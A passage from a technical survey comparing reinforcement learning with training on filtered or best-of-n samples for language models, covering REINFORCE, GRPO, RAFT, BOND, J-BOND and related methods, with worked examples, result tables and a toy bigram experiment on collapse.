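At β = 0 the objective is the average reward. With a yes/no checker, every distribution that produces only valid outputs then scores 1. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy, because the objective has infinitely many best solutions.

A small positive β ranks them, but only weakly. In the example, the filtered distribution scores 1.61β higher than always giving y1. At a β of 0.001 the margin is 0.0016, equivalent to less than a fifth of a percentage point of validity. A sampled estimate of the reward would rarely detect a difference that small.

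When a graded reward has a single highest-scoring answer, the optimal policy at β = 0 always gives that answer. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that measured human preferences exactly. One objection is that a user who wants the best translation has no use for the second best. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

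The case matters in practice because, as Dymetman notes, some recent work recommends dropping the KL penalty as too conservative for long reasoning. Without the penalty, only the starting point and the limited amount of training keep the model near the base policy.

### Where the two methods take the same step

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, samples answers from the current model and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Because ∇π = π ∇ ln π, the average of R(y) ∇ ln π_θ(y) over the model's own answers is exactly the gradient of the average reward. For N answers with rewards of 0 or 1, of which K are correct,

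(1/N) Σ_all R(y_i) ∇ ln π_θ(y_i) = (K/N) × (1/K) Σ_correct ∇ ln π_θ(y_i)

The second factor on the right is the supervised fine-tuning step on the correct answers. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this batch-level equality, and *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) and the technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) prove equivalent results. The only difference between the methods is that reinforcement learning averages over all answers and supervised fine-tuning averages over just the correct ones, which changes the length of the step but not its direction.

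With several prompts, the match requires pooling all the accepted answers. Weighting each prompt equally instead raises the average log success probability, as in the expectation-maximisation account.

The equality holds only while the samples come from the current model. Suppose a toy model has one adjustable score for each of the five answers and applies a softmax to get their probabilities. REINFORCE raises the score of a correct answer at a rate of π(y)(1 − V), and a forward-KL fit to the filtered distribution raises it at a rate of q_f(y) − π(y). At the base policy, the rates for y1, y2 and y3 are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.09 under REINFORCE and twice as large under the forward-KL fit, so the two updates point in the same direction.

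The forward-KL fit and REINFORCE diverge as the model changes. The forward-KL fit stops raising y2's probability once it reaches 0.44, y2's share in the target. REINFORCE has no such stopping point and keeps raising the probabilities of the most common correct answers fastest. If the toy model follows the exact REINFORCE gradient, which has no sampling noise, in tiny steps until it is 99% valid, the shares of y1, y2 and y3 among correct answers change from 20%, 44% and 36% to 4%, 79% and 17%.

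Training on correct samples and drawing new ones after every small step follows the same path as REINFORCE. Refreshing the samples therefore replaces a fixed target, the filtered base policy, with one that moves with the model. The earlier result that repeated filtering preserves the proportions is consistent with this because it assumed that the model fits each round's target completely before the next round.

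Most selection methods lie between these cases because they take many steps on each batch of samples. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* shows that training on a mixture of fresh and stored correct answers is equivalent to REINFORCE plus a weighted contribution from the policy that generated the stored answers.

### What rejected answers contribute

Plain REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 ignores wrong answers. Most practical algorithms subtract a baseline from each reward, usually the average reward for the prompt. If two of eight answers are correct, the baseline is 0.25, so the correct answers get a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. With p as the share of correct answers in the group, the update becomes

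p(1 − p) × (average gradient over correct answers − average gradient over wrong answers)

Features that correct and wrong answers share, such as a standard opening sentence, largely cancel out of this difference.

A fixed baseline does not change the expected update, because ∇ ln π_θ averages to zero over the model's own answers. Including rejected answers therefore reduces noise, sometimes greatly, without changing the objective. On a prompt that the model already solves every time, training only on correct answers still raises the probability of whichever ones were sampled, at the expense of the rest. With a baseline, the update is zero. Even at a success rate of 80%, all four answers in a group of four are correct 41% of the time.

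GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and also divides by the standard deviation, so it too learns nothing from a prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong.

*SRFT* (2025) splits the objective for rewards of +1 and −1 with no baseline into one part that raises the likelihood of correct answers and another that lowers the likelihood of incorrect ones. On a prompt that the model never solves, every sample has a reward of −1. The expected update is zero, but each batch lowers the likelihood of whichever wrong answers it contains, so the prompt adds only noise to the gradient.

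### RAFT against PPO and GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much these differences matter in practice. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, on Numina-Math, which contains about 860,000 math problems. In each iteration, they sampled four answers from the current model for each of 1,024 problems.

RAFT kept only the correct answers. RAFT++ also multiplied each token's contribution by its probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. This importance ratio corrects for samples from an older version of the model, and clipping limits the ratio to prevent very large updates. Without the ratio, several steps on one batch fit that batch's filtered distribution in forward KL, whereas with the ratio and no clipping, they follow the gradient of the current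 model's average reward. RAFT++ is therefore closer to REINFORCE than to rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

They compared both with PPO, GRPO, plain REINFORCE and their own Reinforce-Rej, which drops every problem whose four answers are all correct or all wrong. They tuned each algorithm and measured accuracy over 16 answers per test problem. The first four columns of results are for Qwen.

| Method | Math500 | Minerva Math | Olympiad Bench | Average, Qwen | Average, LLaMA |
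|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.3% | 11.0% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 77.4% | 40.8% | 38.6% | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 80.2% | 44.9% | 43.3% | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE (±1 rewards) | 80.1% | 40.7% | 40.9% | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 79.0% | 39.3% | 39.1% | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 81.3% | 45.5% | 42.2% | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 81.9% | 44.2% | 43.1% | 56.4% | 28.5% |

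RAFT nearly matched PPO on Qwen, and RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO. The results do not report variation between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. RAFT resampled from the current model in every iteration, so its success is weak evidence about how well training on a single pool of samples from the base policy would work.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++'s entropy had also fallen faster. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong answers help maintain exploration. When they let RAFT++ raise a token's probability by up to 28% before clipping took effect, the entropy of the LLaMA model stabilised and its later results improved. Removing clipping made RAFT++ worse than plain RAFT.

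They argue that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE because it discards problems with only wrong answers. In their tests on LLaMA, dropping those problems raised the training reward substantially, while dropping the all-correct ones did little. This fits the calculation for rewards of ±1, but rewards of 0 and 1 would have given all-wrong problems a weight of zero without any filter. It is harder to explain why subtracting the average reward, which also gives those problems a weight of zero, did not improve the reward by itself and increased the KL from the starting model.

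### A controlled comparison from 2026

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with the single-pool version of selection, training Qwen3-4B-Base to filter, transform and count integers in a given range. Selection drew 192 answers to each prompt from the base model once and trained on the correct ones. GRPO drew eight answers per prompt from the current model at each of 300 steps, with no KL penalty. On the easy and mixed sets, which had 100 prompts each, each method sampled 19,200 answers. The curated set contained the 73 mixed prompts that the base model solved sometimes but not always, which are the most useful to GRPO.

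| Training prompts | One round of selection | Three rounds of selection | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | – | 74.3% |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | – | 78.8% |
| Curated | 66.9% | 70.1% | 77.8% |

The base model scored 67.3%, so one round of selection barely changed accuracy. Chaudhry had tuned selection with 27 trial runs but used a single recipe for GRPO. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the base model scored 29.0%, selection scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, and GRPO trained on mixed prompts scored 58.0%. Hard prompts supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in the mixed selection pool.

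Using the curated prompts for selection did not help, so prompt choice alone doesn't explain GRPO's lead. Two further rounds of sampling from the updated model recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, which suggests that fresh samples matter. The rest of the gap may arise because GRPO sampled for 300 rounds rather than three and also used wrong answers. The study covers one synthetic task with three training runs per setting, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other problems.

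### Why on-policy training might help

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why reinforcement learning should beat direct training when both start from the same human preferences. A reward model trained on those preferences cannot contain more information than they do, so its scores for the policy's new answers add no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward models and the policies can represent equivalent sets of functions, and optimisation is exact, then fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preferences.

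Their experiments on summarising forum posts contradicted this prediction. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In the online version, they sampled 25 answers per prompt from the policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same preferences, and trained on the best and worst. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline version's, and the gap remained when they reduced the preference data.

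Swamy and colleagues argue that judging is often easier to learn than generating. To judge a route through a maze, a model only needs to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas generating one requires the right turn at every junction. Training first finds a simple judge, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple judges. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy ranked answers about as well as one the same size as the policy.

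They then tested tasks where judging should be no easier than generating. For two-word summaries, the online advantage shrank to at most about 1 point. It disappeared when the reward measured word overlap with a stored reference summary, because a judge would need to know the reference and could then copy it. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the two-word test is weaker evidence because such short summaries can't differ much in quality.

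The hypothesis supports using a reward model or checker, but it doesn't favor reinforcement learning over selection, because best-of-n distillation also searches for answers that a judge scores highly. The online DPO in these experiments was close to a round of reward selection, with the worst answer added as a contrast. In Chaudhry's comparison, both methods used the same exact checker, so the ease of judging can't explain why GRPO did better.

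Another possible reason is that a model sampling its own answers encounters its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models, which cannot delete tokens they have written. But a reasoning model can correct an error in later text. If the base policy seldom makes such corrections, its filtered samples contain few of them, while on-policy training samples the situations that the current model reaches.

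Among these experiments, the comparison of RAFT++ with GRPO comes closest to isolating the effect of training on wrong answers, since both methods drew fresh samples at every iteration and corrected for stale ones. GRPO, which also trained on the wrong answers, scored 0.2 points higher on Qwen and 0.8 points higher on LLaMA.

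## BOND and the Jeffreys divergence

RAFT doesn't need a formula for the distribution it imitates, because supervised training needs only samples from it. Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead start from the formula for the best-of-n distribution and treat that distribution as an explicit target, q. The formula lets them measure the KL divergence between a model and q in both directions, and their method, BOND (best-of-n distillation), minimises a mixture of the two.

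The best-of-n distribution suits the Jeffreys divergence better than the filtered distribution does. Best-of-n gives positive probability to every answer the base policy can give, so the reverse KL is finite.

### The objective

BOND's objective is

J_w = (1 − w) KL(q || π_θ) + w KL(π_θ || q)

where w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 this is the forward-KL fit of RAFT's first round. At w = 1 it is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is the logarithm of an answer's quantile. The mixture takes its name from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who in 1946 published the version that weights both directions equally.

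The two-peak example from the background section shows the effect of w. The specialist, which nearly always uses algebra, has a forward KL of 1.58 nats and a reverse KL of 0.63. The spread model, which is wrong half the time, has a forward KL of 0.60 and a reverse KL of 1.27. At w = 0.5 the mixture is 1.11 for the specialist and 0.93 for the spread model, so minimizing the mixture favors the spread model. Above a w of about 0.61, it favors the specialist.

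For any w strictly between 0 and 1, the Jeffreys divergence keeps both forward KL's unlimited penalty for dropping a method that the target uses and reverse KL's strong penalty on answers that the target almost never gives. The choice of w affects the final model only if the model can't represent the target or training stops before the model reaches it.

### Estimating the two halves

Minimizing the forward KL term is supervised training on best-of-n samples, as in RAFT. Each training example requires n generations, so this takes a lot of compute when n is large.

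The reverse half averages over the current model's answers. Best-of-n is the optimum of a KL-regularised problem whose reward, r_q(y), is the log-quantile plus a small correction for repeated answers, so the reverse-KL identity gives

KL(π_θ || q) = KL(π_θ || π_0) − (n − 1) E_{y∼π_θ}[ r_q(y) ]

and the gradient is

∇ KL(π_θ || q) = −(n − 1) E_{y∼π_θ}[ ∇ ln π_θ(y) × ( r_q(y) − (1/(n − 1)) ln(π_θ(y)/π_0(y)) ) ]

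This is REINFORCE with r_q as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Sessa and colleagues found that the correction made little difference and dropped it. They also subtracted a baseline, the average return of the other answers in the batch.

BOND estimates the quantile by sampling k answers from the base policy and taking the share that score no higher than y. The (n − 1) multiplier amplifies errors in this estimate. With k = 16, the estimate for a median answer has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. At n = 8, an estimate one standard error too high (62.5%) makes the factor F^(n−1) 4.8 times its true value, and an estimate one standard error too low (37.5%) makes it 0.13 times its true value. The estimate can also be zero, which has no finite logarithm.

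As an alternative, Sessa and colleagues trained a second language model to predict the quantile from the prompt and the answer. Each training label records whether a random base-policy answer scored no higher than the given answer, and they used only one such comparison per prompt. In a summarisation test, this method gave KL divergences very close to those from direct sampling. A learned model can also share information between similar prompts, unlike separate sampling for each prompt.

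### J-BOND step by step

J-BOND is the practical version of the method. It fixes n at 2 and replaces the base policy in the target with an anchor, a second copy of the model that starts as the base policy and slowly follows the trained one. For each prompt, one training step goes as follows:

1. The developer draws two answers from the anchor and one from the current policy, and a reward model scores all three.
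2. The better of the two anchor answers supplies a supervised gradient, with weight 1 − w.
3. The policy's answer gets a reward of −ln 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting ln(π_θ(y)/π_anchor(y)) and a baseline gives the weight for a policy gradient, which enters the update with weight w.
4. After the update, the anchor's parameters move a small step towards the policy's.

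Two samples give a very poor estimate of a quantile, because the estimate could only be 0, one half or 1. J-BOND instead uses the odd reward in step 3, which is roughly right on average. An answer at quantile F loses to one random anchor answer with probability 1 − F and to both with probability (1 − F)², so its average reward is −ln 16 × (1 − F)². For a median answer, this is −ln 16 × 0.25 = ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, because 16 = 2⁴.

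The match is only approximate away from the median. The last two columns below show the factor by which each rule multiplies an answer's anchor probability if training reaches the optimum of the reverse half.

| Quantile of the answer | Log-quantile | Average J-BOND reward | Multiplier, exact best-of-2 | Multiplier, J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | −∞ | −2.77 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −2.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
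| 25% | −1.39 | −1.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 75% | −0.29 | −0.17 | 1.50 | 1.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −0.03 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.91 |

The crude reward's target is thus close to best-of-2. The largest difference is that an answer worse than nearly everything else keeps 12% of its probability. Sessa and colleagues also tried giving a separate reward to answers that beat one anchor sample and lost to the other, but saw no gain.

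At the first step the policy and the anchor are the same model, so the policy's answer is the worst of the three a third of the time, and the average reward is −0.92. Subtracting this average gives the policy's answer a weight of −1.85 if it is the worst and 0.92 otherwise.

J-BOND can also include an extra penalty, γ KL(π_θ || π_anchor). The reverse KL half of the objective already contains this term with weight w, so the extra penalty raises the effective penalty strength from 1 to 1 + γ/w. With w = 0.5 and γ = 1, the strength triples. The pseudocode in both the 2024 preprint and the conference version gives the extra term the wrong sign, which would push the policy away from the anchor, so implementations should follow the written objective for this term.

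### What the moving anchor costs

With a fixed base policy, the developer has to choose n in advance. If n is small, the reward soon stops rising, while a large n increases the computation needed for the forward KL term and makes the quantile errors worse. A moving anchor removes this choice because best-of-2 can be applied repeatedly. If each round matches its target exactly, k rounds reach best-of-2^k, and the developer can stop when the model is good enough.

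Sessa and colleagues first moved the anchor in jumps, copying the policy into it every so many steps. J-BOND updates it at every step instead:

θ_anchor ← (1 − η) θ_anchor + η θ

With η = 0.02, the anchor is roughly an average of the policy's parameters, not of its answer probabilities, over the last 50 steps.

The drawback of a moving anchor is that the policy can drift far from the original model. With a fixed base policy and n = 8, the target is at most 1.2 nats from the base. When answers rarely repeat, ten exact rounds of best-of-2 end 5.9 nats from the original model, and twenty rounds end 12.9 nats away. Neither KL term in J-BOND prevents this, because both measure distance from the anchor, which also moves. A larger γ slows the drift but doesn't limit how far it goes.

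Each further increase in KL divergence also adds less reward. If reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence, as in the experiments that *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites, going from ten rounds to twenty more than doubles the KL divergence but raises the reward gain by only about 47%.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Faster WIND* that plain repeated best-of-n converges to an equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the higher-scoring answer and neither is penalised for moving away from the original model. This is the β = 0 case of the previous section, in which variety has no value. If the developer multiplies a power of the original policy back into the mixture after each round, the process converges instead to an equilibrium of the penalised game.

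The protection this gives depends on β. If answers never tie or repeat, following the update round by round shows that for β above 1 the loop settles at best-of-m sampling from the original policy, with m = β/(β − 1), so m is 2 when β is 2 and 11 when β is 1.1. When β is 1 or less, selection keeps getting stronger until the model starts to repeat its top answers. J-BOND has no such step, so in practice the number of training steps decides how far the model moves.

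### The 2024 experiments

Sessa and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024, on models that are now old. They report most of the results as curves rather than numbers.

BOND tested the mixture directly on XSum, a summarisation task, using a fine-tuned T5 model as the base policy and a second T5 model as the reward, which scored whether the source text supports the summary. The runs used w = 0, 0.5 and 1 with best-of-8 as the target, and estimated each quantile from 16 samples. The even mixture lowered both KL divergences, combining the strengths of the two single-direction runs. It also raised the average log-quantile about as much as reverse KL alone did, and more than forward KL alone. Runs with n = 4 and n = 16 showed the same pattern.

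The lag is consistent with the mass-covering behaviour of forward KL. Sessa and colleagues report no measure of variety beyond the KL divergences, so the same test can't show how much of the base policy's variety each run kept.

On the same task, they compared the moving anchor with fixed targets, using w = 0.5 and an anchor updated every 1,000 steps. Runs with a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving early, sooner for smaller n, while the iterative runs with n = 2 and n = 4 kept improving. The moving anchor took the model further along essentially the same trade-off curve between log-quantile and KL, as the compounding formula implies.

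They then trained Gemma, Google's family of open models, as a conversational assistant. Updating the anchor at every step gave the same reward as updating it every 50 steps, but a clearly lower KL from the original model. On the 2-billion-parameter model, a faster-moving anchor raised the reward faster, and a larger γ improved the trade-off between reward and KL.

The main comparison was on the 7-billion-parameter model, against REINFORCE with a KL penalty of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL than all four REINFORCE runs, and its KL rose steadily during training. Its target, the best-of-n distribution, is not optimal for the raw reward, so J-BOND could beat REINFORCE only because REINFORCE fell short of its own optimum. J-BOND also used three samples per prompt, while REINFORCE used two.

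| Gemma 7B | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | Score against Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 26.6 | 45.4 | 26.8 | 53.3 | 0.04 |
| J-BOND | 31.2 | 54.2 | 28 | 54.1 | 0.07 |

The first four columns are accuracy in percent. For the last, Gemini compared each answer with one from Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and scored it from −1.5 to 1.5. The 8.8-point lead on GSM8K is large, but the difference in Gemini's scores is tiny. Sessa and colleagues tested several saved versions of each model and reported the best, and they did not say how much scores vary between training runs.

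The evidence for mixing on Gemma is a sweep of w over 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, in which 0.5 had the best trade-off. One explanation is that the mixture covers both kinds of error. Another is that it trains on more answers. At w = 0 the policy's own sample contributes nothing to the update, and at w = 1 the anchor's samples are used only to score the policy's sample, so the policy learns from one answer per prompt at either extreme and from two with the mixture. Two gradients with different sources of noise could work better than one even if the direction of KL made no difference, so the sweep cannot separate the two explanations.

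Sessa and colleagues state in their preprint that they used J-BOND to fine-tune the released models Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B, RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B, and CodeGemma 1.1.

### Variational best-of-n and BoNBoN

Two other groups published ways of distilling best-of-n at about the same time. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) derives the same target but minimises only the reverse KL, which is equivalent to BOND at w = 1 with a fixed base policy. The reverse KL term trains only on the policy's own samples, so n is a parameter of the loss, and raising it from 10 to 100 requires no extra generations during training.

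Estimating the quantile does require samples, which BOND draws from the base policy before training begins. On a task of writing positive film reviews, estimates from 250 samples were statistically indistinguishable from estimates from 600 on all 5,000 prompts, and even 32 samples gave competitive results at n = 10. For a summarisation task, BOND fits a smooth exponential curve to the estimated log-quantiles.

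For film reviews generated by a small GPT-2 model, they ran each method at several strengths and looked at the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL. Half of these came from their method, a third from PPO on the raw reward, 10% from DPO and 7% from BoNBoN. Supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n samples gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL, consistent with forward KL lagging on XSum.

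The summarisation test gave a less clear result. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and n = 100, their method beat PPO by a wide margin at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but only matched it at 0.75 and 1. Training shapes the distribution at temperature 1, so the advantage appeared only at temperatures the objective doesn't cover.

Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with reverse KL alone on Gemma 7B, for n from 4 to 512, and J-BOND had the better trade-off. They replaced the careful quantile estimates with their own −ln 16 reward, which they say is the only practical option with millions of prompts. That reward is calibrated for n = 2. At n = 512 its optimum has an average quantile of about 98.5%, compared with 99.8% for true best-of-512, so the target in that run was closer to best-of-66. The comparison also changed both the anchor and the divergence, so it doesn't show which of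 them helped.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue that best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate against the base policy that is possible for a given KL. Best-of-4, for example, has an 80% win rate and a KL of 0.64 nats, while the smallest KL that allows that win rate is 0.62 nats.

Their training method, BoNBoN, adds a contrastive loss on the best and worst of n answers to supervised training on the best one. The contrast has a known target size. A model that matched best-of-n exactly would have raised the log-probability of the best answer, relative to the worst, by an average of

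(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

more than the base policy did. This is 1 nat at n = 2, 5.5 at n = 4 and 18.2 at n = 8. The loss trains the model towards this margin. All the samples come from the base policy, so developers can collect them in advance, and the worst answers, which plain best-of-n distillation throws away, also contribute. But BoNBoN isn't a mixture of the two KL directions. Its contrastive half never looks at what the current model produces, so it can't directly penalise a poor answer that appears in none of the stored pairs.

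In Amini and colleagues' summarisation test, BoNBoN kept up with the other methods only at low temperatures. At high temperatures, its average reward fell close to the starting model's or below it. Amini and colleagues weighted BoNBoN's two losses equally, as its inventors recommend, so a poorly tuned weight is not an obvious explanation for the low rewards.

### Has anyone reproduced the advantage of mixing?

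Later work supports BOND's choice of target, the best-of-n distribution, more than its choice of divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) used 10,000 base-model samples per prompt to estimate the highest reward possible at each KL divergence from the base model, and found best-of-n on or near that limit at every n. This result is for best-of-n sampling itself, so it applies to a distilled model only as far as that model matches the target.

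Yang and colleagues ran the most direct outside test of J-BOND. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. They compared a variant of J-BOND with SPPO, which trains on estimated win rates between the model's own answers, and with their own method, WIND, which adds a KL penalty to a similar win-rate game.

| After three rounds | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
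|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 74.91 | 80.86 | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.12 | 77.36 | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.18 | 79.31 | 8.20 |

J-BOND's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades, fell slightly over the three rounds, from 7.86 to 7.78, so the moving anchor brought no steady improvement in this set-up. The result comes from researchers who proposed a competing method. They did not vary w, so their result does not show how mixing affects the score.

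The closest tests of mixing forward and reverse KL come from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. Several recent papers compared forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also combines two KL terms, but each term compares one distribution with the average of the two. It can't exceed ln 2, so it lacks the Jeffreys divergence's unbounded penalty for missing part of the target.

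*B-OPSD* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to match the predictions it makes when given a brief on the problem, and tested it on competition mathematics. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested agents on GAIA2, a set of multi-step tasks. *KDFP* (2026) measured accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage.

| Accuracy or success rate | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
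|---|---|---|---|
| *B-OPSD*, AIME 2024 | 57.5% | 52.9% | 54.2% |
| *B-OPSD*, HMMT 2025 | 28.6% | 25.6% | 26.4% |
| *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, GAIA2 | 43.0% | 45.3% | 49.2% |
| *KDFP*, HellaSwag without examples | 41.50% | 41.48% | 41.47% |

The mixture is best in none of these rows and worst in two. The differences may be partly noise. The GAIA2 percentages are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, which would put reverse KL five tasks ahead of the mixture. *DOPD* (2026), also on distillation, found the opposite, with Jensen–Shannon ahead of both KL directions, and notes that this contradicts some earlier work. No pattern holds across the four papers. *ToDi* (2025) varies the weight on each KL direction token by token, using a rule derived from the Jeffreys divergence. Because it treats the weights as constants when taking gradients, its training no longer minimises that divergence.

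None of these works varies w on a best-of-n target, so the evidence for the even mixture's advantage still comes from Sessa and colleagues' own experiments. A teacher supplies exact probabilities for every token, whereas BOND must estimate a quantile from a few samples, so a mixture might help in one setting and not the other.

Outside language modelling, *Jeffreys Flow* (2026) applies a true Jeffreys mixture to sampling the states of physical systems, where reverse KL alone tends to lose whole groups of states. Its forward half fits an imperfect set of samples and its reverse half fits the exact target. The paper proves that the best solution has a reverse KL to the target no larger than that of the samples it learned from. A model that copied the samples perfectly would have a forward term of zero, and the optimum's total loss is no higher than that model's, so its reverse term can't be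 larger. The argument would carry over to BOND if the reverse half used the exact target. In physics the energy function gives the target's probabilities up to a constant, but J-BOND has only the −ln 16 rule, so the guarantee would apply to the approximate target in the last column of the quantile table.

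## What each method preserves when the model cannot match the target

When the reward is a yes/no check and β is small, KL-penalised reinforcement learning and training on filtered samples have almost the same target distribution but produce different models. Similarly, in BOND's runs on XSum, forward and reverse KL gave different results with the same best-of-n target. The differences arise because each method gives up something different when the model cannot match its target, or when training stops before it does.

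### Four things a method can preserve

A trained model can do well or badly on four separate counts:

- The odds between accepted answers. If the base policy writes algebraic solutions twice as often as geometric ones, a model that keeps the odds does too.
- Coverage of rare correct answers. An approach that the base policy uses once in a hundred attempts should still turn up in a few hundred samples.
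- Validity, the share of answers that pass the check.
- Closeness to the base policy, measured by KL(π_θ || π_0).

A model can cover the target's correct answers without keeping their relative odds. If an approach falls from 20% of a model's correct answers to 2%, a sample of 256 correct answers will still include it 99% of the time. A model that always gives the same correct answer has perfect validity but covers none of the others.

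Closeness to the base policy depends on the other counts. Write V for the model's validity and Z for the base policy's, and let ⁺ and ⁻ mark a distribution restricted to accepted or rejected answers. Then

KL(π_θ || π_0) = V ln(V/Z) + (1 − V) ln((1 − V)/(1 − Z)) + V KL(π_θ⁺ || π_0⁺) + (1 − V) KL(π_θ⁻ || π_0⁻)

The first two terms are an unavoidable result of higher validity. The third measures how much the proportions among accepted answers change, and the fourth does the same for rejected ones.

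Researchers sometimes check how close a trained model is to the base policy by measuring only how probable its answers are under that policy, but this misses collapse. Kruszewski and colleagues had several trained models each write 16 proofs of one theorem. The proofs from every model were about equally probable under the base policy, even though one model, trained with GRPO, wrote the same proof 16 times. The KL divergence would have revealed the repetition because it also subtracts the entropy of the model's answers.

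Pass@k, the usual measure of coverage, equals 1 − (1 − V)^k on a single prompt. It depends only on the validity V, so a model that repeats one correct proof scores 100% at every k. Averaged over many prompts, pass@k also reflects how correct answers are spread across them. A model that is right half the time on every problem has a pass@16 of almost 100%. A model that is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest has the same pass@1 but a pass@16 of 50%. When pass@k falls at large k, the model has therefore settled on wrong answers to some problems that it used to solve occasionally.

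### When the direction of KL changes the result

Forward and reverse KL are both minimized at the target distribution when the model family contains it, so the direction of KL can change the best solution only when the model cannot match the target exactly.

Training may not reach the best solution in practice. Minimizing forward KL and minimizing reverse KL take the model along different paths, so a run that stops early or gets stuck can produce a different model depending on which KL it minimizes, even when the model family contains the target. A small example from Dymetman shows both effects.

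### A model with 27 possible answers

The example uses the checker described earlier, which accepts a three-token text only if its first and last tokens match. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 possible texts, and the checker accepts nine. Dymetman randomly generated a slightly uneven base policy with a validity of 0.35, then trained a bigram model. A bigram model's next-token probabilities depend only on the previous token, so its choice of last token cannot depend directly on the first. With only 27 texts, every probability and gradient can be computed exactly, so the results contain no sampling noise.

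The forward-KL result is easiest to follow when the base policy is uniform. The filtered distribution then gives each of the nine accepted texts a probability of 1/9, and each middle token is followed equally often by each of the three last tokens. A bigram model predicts the last token from the middle token alone, so its best forward-KL fit picks the last token uniformly at random, as the base policy does. Even training on unlimited accepted texts would leave the model unchanged, with a validity of one third.

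Dymetman's uneven base policy gives nearly the same outcome. The best forward-KL fit mostly preserves the proportions among correct answers but raises validity only from 0.35 to 0.39. Its forward KL to the filtered distribution is 1.02 nats, compared with 1.05 for the untrained base policy. The probability it places on wrong answers accounts for 0.94 of the 1.02 nats, and changed proportions among correct answers account for the other 0.08.

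Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives the opposite result.

| Policy | Validity | Entropy (nats) | Forward KL from filtered (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.35 | about 3.1 | 1.05 |
| Best forward-KL fit | 0.39 | – | 1.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.2 | at least 0.97 | 1.10 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.01 | about 1 | 0.04 | about 6.3 |
| Filtered distribution | 1 | about 2.0 | 0 |

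At a β of 0.2, the model puts 97% of its probability on three texts, 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous token. At 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone, and at 0.01, 99.6%. The six accepted texts in which the middle token differs hold about 49% of the filtered distribution, but the trained model almost never produces them.

Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random base policies. At a β of 0.02, validity averaged 0.996 and entropy averaged 0.23, while the validity of the best forward-KL fits averaged only 0.43.

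The reinforcement-learning model and the forward-KL fit are almost equally far from the filtered distribution in total variation distance, though for opposite reasons. Dymetman's conclusion that the reinforcement-learning model is dramatically further away on every measure is therefore too strong. The distance is 0.67 for the reinforcement-learning model. It must be at least 0.61 for the forward-KL fit, because 61% of that model's answers are wrong and the filtered distribution contains no wrong answers.

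Which failure matters more depends on how the model is used. With a single attempt, the reinforcement-learning model is correct almost every time, while the forward-KL fit is correct 39% of the time. With 16 attempts and a checker, the forward-KL fit also succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, and it can still produce any of the nine accepted texts.

### Collapse when the family contains the target

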